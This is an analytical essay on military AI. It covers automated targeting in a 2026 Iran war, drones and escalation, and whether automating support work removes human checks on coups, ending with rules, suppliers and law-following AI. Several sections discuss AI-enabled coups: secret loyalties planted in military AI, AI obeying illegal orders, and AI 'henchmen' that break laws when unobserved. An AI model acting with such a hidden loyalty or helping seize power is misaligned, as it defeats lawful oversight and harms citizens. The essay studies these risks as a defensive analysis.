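*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts an Axios report that in July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". This is the best clue that munitions were not the main limit at that point, since Cooper should otherwise have had plenty of targets left. But Axios relied on unnamed sources, and shortages of particular weapons may have held strikes back earlier. The exhausted list also doesn't prove that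 staff had found everything worth hitting, since it wouldn't include hidden missile launchers.

Commanders ran short of targets long before they had AI. O'Connor compares Cooper's problem with what General Curtis LeMay said about Korea and Donald Rumsfeld said about Afghanistan. With Maven, commanders probably run short sooner. A government that has hit nearly everything on its list without winning can settle or widen the list, which is escalation. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at the think tank RUSI, said in March that the faster tempo put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly" (RUSI, *AI at war in Iran*, 2026).

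Klare reports a White House breakdown of the targets that includes 1,450 industrial sites, some 1,500 air defences and 2,000 command posts. The White House said all the targets were legitimate, though reporters found destroyed civilian facilities. There is no public evidence that Washington added the industrial sites because it was running out of military ones.

The strikes were not decisive. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and his son later took over. After a month President Trump said the United States was "on the cusp" of ending the threat from Iran. He later signed a deal to end the conflict, but many argue that it favoured Iran, according to *Nobody Didn't See It Coming* (2026), a hostile commentary reposted on a blog. In June, Turse (2026) concluded in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that Trump had achieved none of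 his stated goals. In late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and some of the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, automated targeting may have encouraged escalation before the first strike by making a quick victory look likely. This is plausible, but officials' private expectations are not public, and leaders have often expected short wars without the help of software. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) treats the war as another failure of strategic air power, a problem much older than AI.

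A slower campaign might have left more time for a settlement, but it might also have let Iran rebuild its defences and kill more Americans. The war shows that armed forces can now strike much faster than before without winning sooner, but one war is not enough evidence to tell whether the speed made it wider or longer.

### Uncrewed systems and readiness to use force

Critics have long feared that uncrewed vehicles would make leaders too willing to fight, because leaders lose political support when their soldiers die and these vehicles reduce that loss. When Walsh and Schulzke began testing the idea in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, the case for it rested largely on anecdotes, a few polls and theory. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) reviews later studies, which found that American presidents, security officials and the public are all more willing to send drones than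 crewed aircraft. Sending a drone is a much smaller step than starting a war, so these studies only partly support the critics' fear.

Lin-Greenberg also tested what happens after a rival shoots an aircraft down. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. In every game, a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane. Four teams learned that it was a drone, and three that it was a crewed aircraft whose four crew members had died. Each team had half an hour to plan a response.

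All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while the four that lost a drone preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force instead. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams choosing strikes would be the same three that lost a crew would have been one in 35. Seven games are very few, and the players were planning for a commander instead of answering to voters, but a survey experiment with military officers supported the result. The aircraft were unarmed reconnaissance planes, which do support work, so this study is closer to the subject than most research on drones.

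Some real incidents fit the same pattern. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone that cost $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack, and Trump said it would have made a "big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

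Uncrewed systems may therefore cause more incidents, each less dangerous. Dizikes (2025), in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, reports that Lin-Greenberg now thinks drones have widened the range of situations in which leaders will use force, but that the confrontations often don't escalate.

The overall effect of drones on escalation depends on how freely leaders use them. Suppose, for illustration, that a state loses one crewed reconnaissance plane a year near a rival's border and has a 60% chance of striking back. If it switches to drones, the chance of striking back falls to 10% for each loss. With five losses a year, the chance of at least one retaliatory strike is 41%, lower than with crewed planes. With ten losses, it is 65%, slightly higher. Lin-Greenberg also expects states to lose patience if losses mount, which would make later losses more likely to provoke a strike.

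The same reasoning may apply to the robot supply boats that the US Army wants in the Pacific. A rival that sank one would kill nobody, and Washington could decide not to respond. Washington might also send such a boat through waters where it would never risk a crew, and the rival might be quicker to fire on it. In a long war, driverless convoys would prevent many deaths, but such deaths are one reason voters turn against wars. No experiment has tested any of this with supply vehicles.

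### Better information, fewer accidents and safer supplies

AI could help leaders see more clearly what a rival is doing. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) lists better awareness of the situation among AI's possible benefits. Lin-Greenberg calls a related idea "deterrence by detection". Drones that spot an enemy gathering its forces give the defender time to respond, and an attacker who expects to be seen may decide not to attack. Good information can also reassure a government that no attack is coming.

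But accurate information can also make escalation more likely. In 1914 the German generals knew a good deal about Russia's secret preparations, and this made them press harder for action. Detection reduces escalation if what it reveals is harmless, or if the side that learns of a threat can safely wait.

Software could also prevent some of the accidents that start or worsen crises. In 1988, the combat system on the Vincennes correctly recorded that an Iranian airliner was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew treated it as a hostile fighter. People on the scene have also sometimes made a crisis worse by acting on their own initiative. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American plane without Moscow's permission and nearly provoked American strikes on Cuba's air defences.

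These cases show that people make dangerous mistakes, but not that a force with automated support would make fewer. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged. If AI just copies the way people work now, he said, it can speed up the same error.

Secure supply lines might reduce the pressure to strike first. An army that keeps its fuel and ammunition in a few large depots could lose most of both in the first hours of a war, so it has a reason to attack before the enemy does. Software that managed hundreds of small, scattered stocks could remove that reason. This is only an argument, and it depends on the software surviving. If jamming or false data could stop every delivery at once, as Chinese military writers fear, the enemy would have a strong reason to attack the system at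 the start of a war.

A government that found strange entries in its supply records during a crisis would have to decide whether a fault had caused them or an attack was beginning. If its units could manage for a week with paper records and telephones, it would have time to find out.

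## Effects on who controls the armed forces

A leader who relies on people to answer the army's telephones and fill in its forms needs at least some of their consent. This matters most when the leader uses the army against their own country, for example to close a parliament or crush a protest. If software did the work, the leader would need fewer people and might need less consent.

### The argument from dependence on cooperation

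The idea is much older than today's AI. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the political theorist Hannah Arendt repeated a forecast that robot soldiers would replace human ones "within a very few years", but more than half a century later armies still consist mostly of people. In a passage that opens the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she argues that no government has ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by letting one man with a button destroy whomever he liked.

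Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the modern version of the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Even dictators depend on many people. Soldiers supply force, civil servants carry out policy and workers keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's work.
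3. Somebody could make the AI loyal to one person or a small group.
4. A leader with such AI could therefore seize or keep power without other people's support.

The second premise is a forecast. Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond the systems of the time. AI models have improved a great deal since then, but no army has robots that could replace its infantry. The argument also covers combat forces, and its proponents worry most about armed robots, so it can't simply be applied to software that orders truck parts.

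The third premise concerns people's choice of whom military AI should obey. Forethought expects strong pressure to build military AI that follows the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask for the AI's obedience. If designers trained the AI to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, it might obey an illegal order. Forethought expects such choices to receive less scrutiny in a war or another emergency.

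### Why a small part of an army can be enough

Coup plotters can usually win without defeating the rest of the army. For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that in such a game, each person has an incentive to do what others are doing. Officers don't want to fight their comrades or end up on the losing side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the claim becomes more believable and may soon come true.

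Davidson applied this to machines in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He said a plotter with the secret loyalty of 10% of an automated force could win if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Singh's critics think he leaves out too much. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) objects that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that beliefs about who had the right to rule decided some earlier coups. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers had sympathisers among the senior generals until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites a coup in Singh's book that failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. In a coup, people probably do consider who is going to win, but many also consider whom they ought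 to obey.

Support staff can influence a coup out of proportion to their numbers, because others can see whether they are working. When a troop train stalls, undecided officers take it as a sign that the plotters lack support. If software keeps supplying fuel to whoever has the right password, those officers may conclude that the supply service has joined the coup. Plotters' doubts about their own troops also matter. Orbach recounts that the plotters in Moscow in 1991 called off an attack on the parliament because they were almost certain their troops would refuse. A leader with obedient machines would have one less reason to hesitate.

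### Tankers over Turkey and helicopters over Seoul

The coup attempt in Turkey on 15 July 2016 depended on people who refuelled aircraft but did not fire the weapons. The plotters used F-16 fighters to intimidate crowds and bomb the parliament. Turkish officials accused officers at Incirlik Air Base of refuelling the jets in flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top officers at Incirlik Air Base arrested in Turkey coup attempt* (2016). TRT World's *F-16s were aerially refueled 20 times during the failed coup* cites radar records of three tanker aircraft and at least 20 refuellings. The first tanker stayed out for nearly eight hours. The Americans at Incirlik refused the base commander's request for asylum, and Turkey then arrested him, according to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016).

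TRT World is a state broadcaster, and the government had a strong motive to find culprits. But if its account is right, the crews of three tanker planes could have forced the jets to land by refusing to refuel them, and they chose to refuel them instead. The coup failed because President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks.

In South Korea, some support staff did refuse. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Their helicopters needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to enter Seoul's airspace. According to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025), Kim refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for, which delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes.

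The delay was probably shorter. *On the day martial law was declared* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports, from a transcript of the radio traffic, that the helicopters waited about 12 minutes, until 23:11. Even counting from the first refusal, which Won puts at 22:46, the wait was only about 25 minutes.

The hold may still have mattered. After dropping the first troops, helicopters went back for more, and one landed at the Assembly at 01:14, about 12 minutes after 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law. Without the hold, the reinforcements would have arrived during the vote if everything else had gone the same way. However, the soldiers already there had not stopped the vote, and a few dozen more might not have either.

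Military lawyers also objected that night. Won credits Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the army's 1st Corps, with keeping the corps in barracks by reporting that its orders were illegal. Other corps sent troops. Combat officers also resisted, including a colonel who told his men not to cross the bridge to the Assembly, so support staff do not deserve all the credit.

Software doing Kim's job would have refused as often as he did if it required a stated purpose for every flight, and nobody could have intimidated it. But the crews were telling air controllers that they were on an "emergency mission", and software that recognised that category might have cleared them at once.

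### Automated support and human soldiers

As long as soldiers are human, a leader who wants to close a parliament has to find soldiers willing to enter it. Automating supply or air control doesn't change that. In Seoul, according to Won, the soldiers avoided violence and never fired at citizens. But automating support work could remove the time soldiers have to learn what they are part of and lawmakers have to reach the building.

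Automating support work might have a larger effect in a slow takeover. Political scientists use the term "executive coup" for an elected leader dismantling the checks on their own power, often over years, as Davidson thinks happened in Venezuela. Much of this is office work, such as watching opponents, enforcing the law selectively and deciding which officers to promote. Forethought argues that AI loyal to the leader could help with this from within government, even if no army used it. A personnel program could search every officer's record for signs of disloyalty in an afternoon, helping the leader choose who serves in a force that is still human.

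Needing fewer helpers also makes a plot easier to hide. Suppose that each person asked to help has a 2% chance of warning somebody outside. With 100 helpers, the chance of at least one warning is 87%. With ten it is 18%. (The 2% is an illustration.)

Rulers can evidently make security forces less likely to refuse orders without automating them, by splitting them into specialised branches. In research summarised by Peace Science Digest, the likelihood that an average country's forces defect during an opposition campaign falls from 76% with minimal specialisation to 14% with a moderate amount. The association may not be entirely causal.

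Crackdowns on protest last longer than most coups, which gives quiet refusals more time to have an effect. Chenoweth and Stephan find in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that mass participation in nonviolent campaigns helps to shift loyalties, including within the military. In *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (2016), Gates, Dahl and Nygård count shirking as a form of defection, in which security forces stand by and don't carry out orders to repress. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates find in *Disaggregating Defection* (2025) that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, public criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and side-switching are more likely in violent campaigns.

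Shirking suits support staff better than other forms of defection, because a driver only has to deliver the riot police late. An automated dispatch system would send their bus on time. But these studies cover security forces as a whole, so they don't show how much of the shirking drivers and clerks did.

### Armed robots and human mechanics

The reverse case is an army that can fight without soldiers but still relies on people for fuel and repairs. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, expects something like this, with machines fighting and humans shifting to maintenance, refinement and training. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade took Russian positions near Lyptsi with no Ukrainians on the battlefield, though soldiers piloted its machines remotely.

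Severini says that draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny become "solved problems" once robots predominate. This goes too far as long as robots need people to charge them, because those people could mutiny. Roger Berkowitz, writing for the Hannah Arendt Center, accepts that no tyrant is fully independent but doubts that technicians would rebel. He argues that programmers and electricians can justify their work to themselves far more easily than people who arrest or kill dissenters. German railway clerks who scheduled deportation trains without ever seeing one were similarly distant from the result.

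How quickly a refusal takes effect matters at least as much as whether a worker is willing to refuse. The attempts in Seoul and Turkey were effectively over by the next morning. A mechanic who refuses to service a drone may take days to ground it, and a supplier who withholds spare parts may take months. The person who refuels it, reloads it or swaps its battery can stop it within hours. An automatic charging station would therefore remove a more useful check on a coup than a program that predicts engine faults. In an occupation or a crackdown lasting months, a mechanic's refusal would have time to take effect.

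Armed robots and automated support are more dangerous together than separately. As long as people do either the fighting or support work such as refuelling, someone plotting a coup still needs a group of them to take part.

### The case for obedience

The number of refusals understates how much support staff restrain leaders, because it leaves out the orders that leaders never give because they expect a refusal. The Moscow plotters' cancelled attack is a known example, and there may be many others that never became public. Automation could therefore remove a real check, even though most support staff obey orders and the Incirlik crews apparently obeyed the wrong people.

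Refusal can also help a coup, as it did in 1920, when German generals refused to fire on Kapp's troops and so let them into Berlin. Standing idle protects the crowd during a peaceful uprising, but during a coup it helps whoever moved first, which is why the plotter Davidson describes needs only 10% of the machines. Designers therefore can't make an automated army harmless just by having it stop when it is unsure.

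Elected leaders are also entitled to have their lawful orders carried out. If voters choose a government that promises to end a war, transport staff who refuse to bring the troops home are not protecting democracy. Even Won, who admires the Korean officers, writes that it is normally "not even desirable" for lower officials to question orders. Support staff are unelected, and a court is usually a better judge of whether an order is legal.

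Software could strengthen lawful control of the armed forces. If every large release of fuel at Incirlik had needed the defence ministry's approval during Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, the government might have kept the tankers on the ground. But a president carrying out an executive coup could use the same system to cut off supplies to units that sided with parliament. The system strengthens whoever is registered in it as the authority, and in a constitutional crisis people disagree about who that should be.

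Better records are a more dependable benefit of automation. Yoon said he had intended only a minimal deployment. The radio transcript, which a member of parliament obtained, shows crews repeatedly checking whether they had enough fuel for another trip, and Kang and Kim treat this as evidence that commanders meant to send more troops. One crew had forgotten its flight log, which could not happen with an automatic log. In February 2026 a court found Yoon guilty of insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, according to the encyclopaedia article *2024 South Korean martial law crisis*. Transcripts and logs help only if an outsider can get them before somebody deletes them.

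### System administrators, engineers and update rights

The software that replaces clerks still needs people to run it. System administrators decide who can log in and can often open other people's files. Data engineers maintain the records the software relies on, and contractors' engineers repair and adapt the software. People with update rights can send new code to every vehicle or office at once, and could in principle change whose orders a machine accepts.

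The US National Security Agency (NSA) learned in 2013 how much it depended on the people who ran its networks. Edward Snowden, one of about 1,000 such administrators, gave journalists secret documents about its surveillance programmes. The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes* (2013) reports that the agency's director, Keith Alexander, then announced that it would cut its administrators by about 90%, mostly through automation. The agency had begun this work before the leaks but sped it up afterwards. In *Protecting Against Leakers*, Schneier agreed with the principle, writing that the best defence is to need fewer trusted people.

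A smaller staff is less likely to include a leaker. If, for illustration, one administrator in 1,000 would disclose secrets, a staff of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one leaker, and a staff of 100 has about a 10% chance. Cutting staff lowers the risk of disclosure equally for legitimate secrets and for abuses.

Alexander's plan was also hard to carry out. In August 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA had not reduced its number of "privileged users", the people with more access than normal work requires, and had not fully put in place the technology to monitor them. The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Their explanation was that the agency lacked an overall strategy (Government Executive, 2017). The published audit omits the numbers, and not all privileged users are system administrators, so it doesn't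 show how far Alexander's plan got. But three years after the leak, the NSA still depended on many trusted insiders, despite having plenty of money and a strong motive to reduce their number.

Armies also depend increasingly on people outside government. Severini argues that military power is shifting from citizens to the firms that make the machines. Companies place their own engineers inside military units, and over time even auditing the software requires knowledge that only the firm has. A government could nationalise the firm, but its best staff might leave. Severini recounts that during the Iran war, SpaceX and the Pentagon argued over the subscription tier for controlling uncrewed munitions, and that the cost of each drone doubled. A company can evidently use its leverage for profit as well as for principle, and some have set limits on military use of their products.

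### Are technicians a stronger check?

Support staff have refused most effectively when nobody could replace them in time, when they had another authority to obey and when they knew what the work was for. The table applies these conditions to the technical staff. Its entries are judgements, not findings from a study.

| Group | Could a leader replace them in time? | Another authority to obey? | Do they know the purpose? |
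|---|---|---|---|
| System administrators | Often, if others have the same access | Law, inspectors, legislators | They could find out, but may not look |
| Data engineers | Slowly | The same, if they work for the state | Sometimes, from the records |
| Contractors' engineers | Slowly, because the firm has the know-how | Their employer | Partly, if they work beside the unit |
| People with update rights | Not quickly, if few have the keys | Depends on who employs them | Not necessarily |

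These people seem harder to replace than the sailors at Port Chicago were. A small team can also agree to refuse in one conversation, whereas the Russian railwaymen needed a union with a telegraph to coordinate their refusal.

Automation makes passive refusal harder. A driver could stop a convoy by reporting sick, but an automated convoy leaves even if its administrator stays home. To stop it, the administrator has to close an account or shut down a server, which a prosecutor could call sabotage. That takes more courage than reporting sick and is much harder to disguise as an accident. Passive refusal still works against software that needs constant attention, though it would probably take weeks.

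Small teams are also easy to watch. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* describes a rule the NSA introduced after the Snowden leaks, under which an administrator could reach key information only with a second administrator present. Such a rule makes it harder for one person to leak information or shut down a system. It also forces a leader who wants an illegal change to the software to persuade two people. This is valuable because someone with update rights could help a coup or even start one. Forethought warns that developers could build a secret loyalty into military AI, and that the risk is greater if all of it comes from one supplier.

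Who chooses the technicians may matter most. Suppose half of an army's 1,000 technicians would obey an unlawful order and a leader needs ten of them. If a neutral body picked the ten at random, the chance that all ten would obey would be about one in 1,000. A leader who could choose them would have 500 willing people to pick from. Before automation, when the same operation needed 600 technicians, even that leader would have had 100 too few.

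Technicians are likely to be a stronger check than clerks and drivers against an outsider, such as a general who seizes a headquarters without the passwords. They are probably a weaker check against a sitting leader who appoints them, and clerks and drivers were already a weak check against such a leader. The leader may not have to dismiss anyone, since a superior can move access to another account, as the White House moved Mark Sandy's signing authority in 2019.

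## Rules, suppliers and software as replacement checks

A leader who appoints the technicians can usually find one who will obey, so an armed force that automates support work may want checks that don't depend on who holds a post. Legislators can write rules for the software, and its suppliers can limit what customers do with it. Engineers can build software that refuses unlawful orders or pauses until a person acts. Governments and companies have tried some of these checks, though mostly for weapons.

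### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The best-known American rule on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before operational use. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", test the weapon in realistic conditions and give operators a clear way to switch its functions off.

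Hardly any of this applies to support work, because the directive excludes unarmed vehicles and any autonomous system that isn't a weapon. It doesn't cover a driverless truck full of artillery shells, though it would if the Army added a gun that software could aim. It also doesn't cover programs that order spare parts or pay bills.

Targeting platforms such as Maven are harder to classify. The directive covers software that points out possible targets to a weapon's operator, but a separate program that ranks buildings on a list isn't clearly part of any weapon. Even if it were, the weapon would probably count as semi-autonomous because a person still selects the targets, and semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior officials' approval.

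The deputy defense secretary can also waive the approvals if a military need is urgent. *The NDAA* by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explains that, under the defence law for 2026, the Pentagon has to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days and give unclassified reasons. This can't prevent a waiver, but Congress learns of it while the weapon may still be in use. The public learns much less. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

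The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September with no public sign of an update, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

Congress may extend the directive to some support work. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would cover software that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force, including operational planning, target development and the choice of weapon. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change". He says ordinary planning has built-in checks and balances because it brings together many people with different expertise. AI may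 consider the same factors, but he thinks it is almost impossible to see how it weighed them. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also wants oversight of planning software, but he worries that officials will be slow to loosen the restrictions as the software improves.

The Senate committee's draft has more detail about stopping a system. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), people would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would also have to record its target data and logic, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. Near misses include errors that somebody caught, so the reports could provide some of the missing evidence on how well human checks work. But the office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

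Some analysts would go further and change the definition of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* would only tighten the existing terms. The wider definition would clearly cover Maven, but neither approach settles how to treat a supply program that reports to a commander that an attack is feasible. Lawyers could disagree about whether such a program influences a decision to use force or only counts trucks. A better test for support work might be whether the software replaces a step where a person could have stopped the operation.

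### Rules that cover support work

Other rules cover AI outside weapons. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for both combat and non-combat AI. One requires the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, defines military AI to include finance, payroll and promotion software.

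Joint Publication 4-0, *Joint Logistics*, the American doctrine on supply, describes the job rather than the technology. Logistics staff have to estimate whether the force can support each plan under consideration, whatever tools they use.

| Rule | Does it cover support software? | What it asks of users | How binding is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon | Nothing, for other software | Binding, with waivers |
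| Pentagon AI principles | Yes | Judgement, care and responsibility | Official policy, in general terms |
| Joint Publication 4-0 | It covers the work, with or without software | Estimate whether the force can supply the plan | Commanders may depart from it |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Understand the system, assess its risks and know who is responsible | Binding within the ministry |
| Political Declaration | Yes, even payroll | Train to understand the system's limits | Voluntary |

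Kahn and colleagues quote the Declaration's provision on training, which covers people who "use or approve the use of" military AI and mentions automation bias. Such training is useful, but a supply clerk who knows that a program can be wrong still needs time to check it and the authority to hold a shipment. The logistics estimate comes closer to a check, since a named officer has to say whether a plan will work. If software writes the estimate and the officer only signs it, the staff can meet the wording of the doctrine without anyone checking the plan.

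### Procurement and speed targets

A rule that requires a stop has no effect until somebody writes the stop into a contract and pays for testing it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* (2025) that accidents blamed on operators often begin years earlier, when the armed force buys and develops the software. In the traditional method, officials finalize the requirements at the start, and the people who will use the software see it only near the end, when changes are expensive.

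One of Ding's cases is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017. Sailors were using touchscreens to transfer control of the engines from one console to another. They also transferred control of the steering without realising it, and thought the steering had failed. By the time they regained control, the ship had turned into the tanker's path, and ten sailors died. The Navy later decided to bring back physical throttles, which sailors had said they preferred.

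Ding also studies the Vincennes and Patriot accidents, which psychologists usually attribute to what the crews trusted, and contrasts these failures with the 2021 airlift from Kabul. During the airlift, developers worked closely with the flight planners and could quickly repair the planning software when it had trouble handling the load. Four cases can't show how often bad procurement causes accidents, and poor training also contributed to the McCain collision. But the argument applies well to support work, because the clerk who used to phone units about odd requests knows which ones deserve a call, and a developer who never meets the clerk will probably automate all of them.

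American policy now pushes buyers hard to move fast. Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release. Basumallik and colleagues quote the strategy's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but the first assessments aren't due until January 2028. A model released in January 2026 could therefore have been in use that February, 23 months before its assessment was due.

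The assessment also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. That includes Maven, which has over 100,000, but would exclude a program that prepares targets for a team of 20, even though its mistakes could kill more people than those of a popular office assistant.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept that the Pentagon had too many barriers to adopting AI, but object that it removed them without building replacements. The January strategy created a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. In May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced AI on its most secret networks to eight, but did not expand its testing, staff or legal capacity to match. Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 calls for reliable and controllable AI, but Kane and Chaudhry find that it neither names an office to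 ensure this nor funds the work.

They also argue that testing can speed up adoption, because troops stop using systems they don't trust and have no good reason to trust a model when nobody knows how it fails. The error rates they cite are out of date, since they come from a test of short factual questions published in 2025 and models have improved greatly since then. The July deadline for demonstrations of the Pentagon's priority AI projects is better evidence for their case, because the Pentagon missed it despite having removed the barriers.

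Pressure to use AI also comes from individual managers. In September an official told Vincent that staff may not bring a document into the official's office without first running it through AI at least once (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The official wanted them to learn a new skill. A similar order could require staff to say what they checked without AI, which would take a minute or two per document.

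Shared platforms make procurement decisions more important. If Maven's developers require a check of recent images, every unit that plans targets on the platform must do it, and no local commander can skip it. But the developers could also remove the check for every unit to save time. With separate systems, a cautious unit could keep its own check even if others dropped theirs.

The software that contains the stop also keeps changing, and AI now writes some of the changes. The Pentagon's chief information officer approved procedures for AI-assisted software development that took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). After any update, somebody has to test whether the stop still works. Directive 3000.09 already requires such retesting for the safety features of weapons, and a contract could require it for a payment system.

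### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, whose Claude models ran inside Maven, tried to use its contract as a check by seeking terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of American citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that it needed to use software for "all lawful purposes". A force in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier to decide whether it meets the supplier's terms, and the law already limits what the force may do.

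Negotiations broke down, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. The Arms Control Association counts the designation among several "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Anthropic went to court and won an early ruling in California. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, accused the company of choosing a friendly court. In September, a second case was still before an appeals court in Washington, which had not suspended the designation.

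Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven had moved "months ago", and that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael had reason to present the change favourably, but nobody has reported that it stopped any operation. American forces also used Claude in the war against Iran, which began just as the dispute reached its peak.

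The refusal failed for much the same reason as the one at Port Chicago. The Pentagon could replace the supplier, though it took months instead of hours. Michael has since called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whichever company made it. Suppose that any supplier has a 30% chance of rejecting a particular use and that suppliers decide independently. With one supplier, there is a 30% chance that the Pentagon has nobody to do the work. With eight, the chance that all of them refuse is less than one in 10,000. But the chance that at least one refuses rises to 94%. A larger number of suppliers therefore makes a refusal much less likely to stop anything and more likely to happen, and a public refusal can alert legislators and journalists. (The 30% is an illustration, and companies that compete for the same contracts don't decide independently.)

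Anthropic's limits would have replaced few of the checks that support staff provide. They did not cover ordering fuel or scheduling flights, and a strike like the one on the school in Minab would have complied with them, because people approved it. A supplier could set terms for support work, such as a minimum review time for target files, but it would have trouble checking whether its customer followed them on a classified network.

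The government has a good argument about legitimacy, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can limit military operations for good reasons can also do it for bad ones, such as to get a higher price. NSPM-11 therefore orders agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade a military AI system, or materially change it without federal approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. A hidden switch controlled by a supplier would be dangerous in a war, because an enemy could steal it or the supplier could demand payment not to use it.

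If a company states a condition openly before it signs, the government can reject it and buy elsewhere, as it did here. A company that had to sell for every lawful purpose would have to accept uses that the law does not yet address. The law is a weak limit on surveillance if no statute covers what AI can now do with data that the government can already legally buy. Congress could settle both of Anthropic's questions. The Senate committee's draft would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but the Arms Control Association finds it less specific on domestic surveillance than bills from several Democratic senators.

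### Software that refuses unlawful orders

A check built into the software would not depend on a supplier or clerk being willing to refuse. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse actions that would break important laws, even when their users order them. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that stay loyal to a person and break the law whenever they are likely to get away with it. They consider the danger greatest in government, where such agents could replace officials who might have refused illegal orders.

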